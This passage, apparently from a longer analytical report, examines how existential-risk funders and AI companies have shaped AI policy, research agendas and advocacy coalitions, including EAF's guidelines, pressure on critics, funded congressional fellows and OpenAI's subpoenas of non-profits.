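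The documents confirm part of his account. A footnote credits Beckstead with the examples of unacceptable violence, so he helped with EAF's guidelines as well as writing his own. In December EAF said it had worked with him on both. It also said it expected its guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. So EAF itself connected the guidelines with the money, and the funder openly wanted its grantees to change their emphasis.

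The documents do not show that Open Philanthropy would have refused the grant if EAF had written no guidelines. EAF recommended Beckstead's dissertation, but the documents do not show that he asked it to. Open Philanthropy's unwillingness to answer would fit a hidden condition, but press officers often decline to discuss a grant when there is nothing to hide. Knutsson thinks EAF may have softened the wording of its guidelines after he complained, but he had no copy of the July version and EAF would not give him one.

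Knutsson doubts that fear of violence was the whole motive. He points out that the same philosophers had promoted consequentialist views, which critics say could also justify killing. This is a reasonable challenge, though Beckstead asked his own side to emphasise ideas that discourage extremism. Knutsson admits he lacks conclusive evidence for some of his claims, and he published without asking the people he criticised for comment. He says he didn't ask them partly because he feared for his safety and partly because he would not have trusted their answers.

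EAF later admitted that it should have consulted more widely and published the guidelines sooner. Much of the suspicion came from the secrecy, since most of the requests look mild and both documents included an instruction to put the truth first. A civil-rights group considering a grant from an existential-risk funder could avoid similar suspicion by asking the funder to put all its expectations in writing and publishing the reply.

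### Pressure on critics inside the field

Two years later, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, published a paper criticising the field's dominant approach, which they called "techno-utopian". They argued that this approach mixed contested values into the analysis of risk. In an accompanying post in December 2021, they wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors because of the paper. More than twenty people had reviewed it, and the published text was the 28th version.

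According to Cremer and Kemp, senior scholars warned them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending those funders. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fear was justified. Other effective altruists thanked them in private but would not criticise the field under their own names.

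Several funders replied within days. MacAskill apologised for what the critics had been through and offered to find money for critical work. Beckstead wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his funding decisions. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for his organisation. Jonas Vollmer, who had co-written EAF's guidelines and by then ran a set of grant-making funds, said he was interested in paying for critiques.

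Other readers thought the paper covered too much and asserted more than it argued. One complained that it treated Bostrom unfairly by presenting his discussion of mass surveillance in a hypothetical world as a proposal for the real one. Some reviewers may therefore have advised against publication simply because they thought the paper was weak. But this would not explain the warnings about money that Cremer and Kemp say they received from several people.

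Funders' promises to welcome criticism also don't show that researchers feel free to criticise them. A researcher who expects punishment may stay silent even if no funder would punish anyone, and a funder who never sees the withheld criticism will sincerely believe that criticism is welcome. This is especially likely where a few funders support most of the jobs. A public promise helps, but grants to known critics would help more.

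Accounts like Knutsson's and Cremer and Kemp's are good evidence of how pressure can work, because they include messages, dates and details that an outsider could not have guessed. But they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because published complaints could make the problem look either more or less common than it is. Funded people with a grievance have more reason to write about their funders than those who worked undisturbed, but people who still depend on the money have a strong reason to say nothing.

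Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues tried to describe the field more systematically in a 2024 study of its "epistemic culture", the habits by which a community decides what it knows. They examined careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence, that a fairly small group had outsized sway over policy, and that members relied heavily on trust and reputation, which risked making everyone think alike. A summary of an earlier talk by Ahmed, from Princeton's technology-policy centre CITP, adds that members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which ensured that their views would keep reaching the public debate.

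Prizes and careers advice can steer a field even when grant agreements set no conditions. A student who wants a job will study the questions that win prizes and read the authors that advisers recommend. The research describes how this works but cannot show what the same people would have studied with different funders. It also largely left out the AI ethics community, so it cannot show whether ethics researchers are less conformist. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

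### Paying for access in Washington

Funders can also pay for people to work inside government. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that the network could crowd out other worries about AI and benefit leading companies with ties to the funder. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert.

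*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published a week after Politico's report, described several well-funded new policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some of the groups wanted limits on developing advanced models. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole network served the companies building such models, although a particular fellow or group might still have favoured those companies.

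Outside bodies often lend staff to Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973. Open Philanthropy's case was more troubling because one donor with strong opinions about AI was paying for many of the specialists in a new subject, and legislators had few others to ask. A fellow can affect a bill without being instructed to, because if the only person in the office who understands AI models worries mostly about bioweapons, the senator may hear about that risk first.

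The reporting shows that the money bought access, but not what that access changed. To show influence, a reporter would need drafts that a fellow wrote or changed, or a comparison with similar offices that had no fellow. Foundations that care about workers or discrimination could fund their own fellows, which would address the imbalance more directly than boycotting the offices that already have fellows.

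### From private meetings to public campaigns

By 2026 some people in the existential-risk movement thought that access had not achieved enough. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that long preferred private talks with researchers, executives and officials, because its members feared that publicity would start a race to build dangerous systems. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* was meant to warn about the danger, but it helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

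Insiders had been criticising the AI safety movement for some time. Seventeen prominent safety experts, surveyed in about 2024 on their community's mistakes, named "being too insular" among the main ones. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that an outsider could hardly tell the movement's stated motives from a deliberate pursuit of power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, compared the situation to one in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. These speakers were criticising their own side, so their remarks deserve more weight than the same remarks from an opponent.

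Some of the effort now goes into reaching the public. Akshyae Singh co-founded an accelerator whose eight-week Frame Fellowship helps people make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Yudkowsky and Soares, who for decades had treated public persuasion as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. The following month a protest outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Singh, who grew up in India, asked how such a group could design a solution that benefited him without knowing how he felt.

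Organisers disagree about whether to campaign on present harms as well as existential risk. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for Humans First, argues that the movement will never have as much money as the industry and needs allies with voters behind them. John Sherman, who runs a campaign about extinction, is willing to take "side roads" through worries about children and data centres. Leicht, the policy commentator who favours a deal with the tech right, fears that a popular movement would drop existential risk from its demands and damage the credibility of its experts. A small present-harms institute that fears absorption has the same worry, but in this case the better-funded side expects to lose control of the agenda.

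Sherman's career shows that an organisation may find it hard to work with AI companies and rally the public at the same time. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. An organisation that advises company leaders could hardly keep a spokesman who had said this, even as a figure of speech, but blunt speakers often attract an audience.

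Paid outreach is also easy for opponents to criticise. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed such efforts as propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money". Investors and AI executives are spending heavily too, and their political network, Leading the Future, claims to have raised $140 million. Even so, a union that publicly supports a campaign will want to know who is paying for the videos, because its members may find out later.

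### Whether present-harms groups can afford to refuse

TechEquity, the Californian group Bracy leads, heads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil-rights, consumer and privacy groups. She writes that it has made progress on policy but cannot afford the public campaigns that would turn anger about AI into votes. Right-wing groups and AI safety groups have more money, she says, and the safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us". Häggström, whose sympathies lie with safety, had the opposite impression, perhaps because people notice attacks on their own side more readily.

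Bracy nevertheless accepted the Future of Life Institute's invitation to New Orleans. She had never met 97% of the people there, who included religious leaders and parents whose children had been hurt or died after using chatbots. She left wondering why she had not known about their organisations, and thought they could help progressives talk about AI in less abstract terms. She does not mention having to give up any demands. Her account is a good guide to what a willing participant can gain, but people who found the invitation objectionable would not have attended, so accounts like hers leave out their experience.

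Some present-harms groups have enough independent money to turn such offers down. Unions are funded by their members' dues. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million from established foundations, whose joint programme, Humanity AI, has since supported DAIR and the AI Now Institute. One grant of this kind can allow a small institute to refuse on principle without having to close.

American tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, so Humanity AI can fund research and organising more easily than lobbying. Wealthy individuals can give directly to lobbying organisations, which helps the existential-risk side because much of its money comes from a few rich donors. A group with a foundation grant but no lobbyist may therefore want a partner that has one.

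The two sides' funders are also connected. The Omidyar Network belongs to Humanity AI and sits on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition with the Future of Life Institute. There is no sign that Omidyar has asked its grantees to cooperate with the institute. But a grantee that depends on one of these funders might hesitate to denounce the funder's partner, much as the scholars who advised Cremer and Kemp did.

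### The costs of association

An existential-risk organisation's reputation can also hurt its allies, and such organisations have critics in both parties. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil", while people in Silicon Valley consider them almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren. A progressive group that joins these organisations may therefore lose allies on the left without gaining any in the industry.

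Under President Trump, the sharpest attacks came from the government. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state AI laws. He and other technology investors also attacked advocacy groups for their ties to effective altruism. Such attacks can make a child-safety group look as if it is serving someone else's agenda, even if it wanted the same law before it had heard of effective altruism. A group that takes no money from funders linked to effective altruism can at least use its accounts to show that.

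Violence by strangers is another risk. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public forum run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. EAF and Beckstead had worried in 2019 that reasoning about the fate of the world might lead somebody to violence. EAF was mainly worried about people who would welcome extinction, but the suspect had apparently written that he feared it.

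In 2025, OpenAI put more direct pressure on at least seven non-profits that had criticised it by subpoenaing their documents. The company was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena while he was having dinner with his wife. OpenAI demanded private messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees and, according to Calvin, communications about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring at the time.

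Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode said Musk was not funding it. It was fair to ask about funding in such a lawsuit, but it is harder to see why the company needed correspondence about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that what the company was doing did not seem great, and acknowledged that saying so might risk his career.

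Keeping away from existential-risk organisations would not have protected every critic of OpenAI. The company also subpoenaed the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity that had helped organise opposition to the restructuring. Neither is mainly concerned with extinction, so being a prominent opponent of the company was apparently enough to draw a subpoena.

An alliance could make legal demands for documents more burdensome, because a company that sues or subpoenas one partner can ask for its correspondence with the others. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog that received a subpoena, said that insurers had since refused to cover his organisation. A large union has lawyers to handle such demands, but a group with three employees may not. Before joining a campaign against an AI company, a small group could ask its richer partners to agree in writing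 to pay its legal costs.
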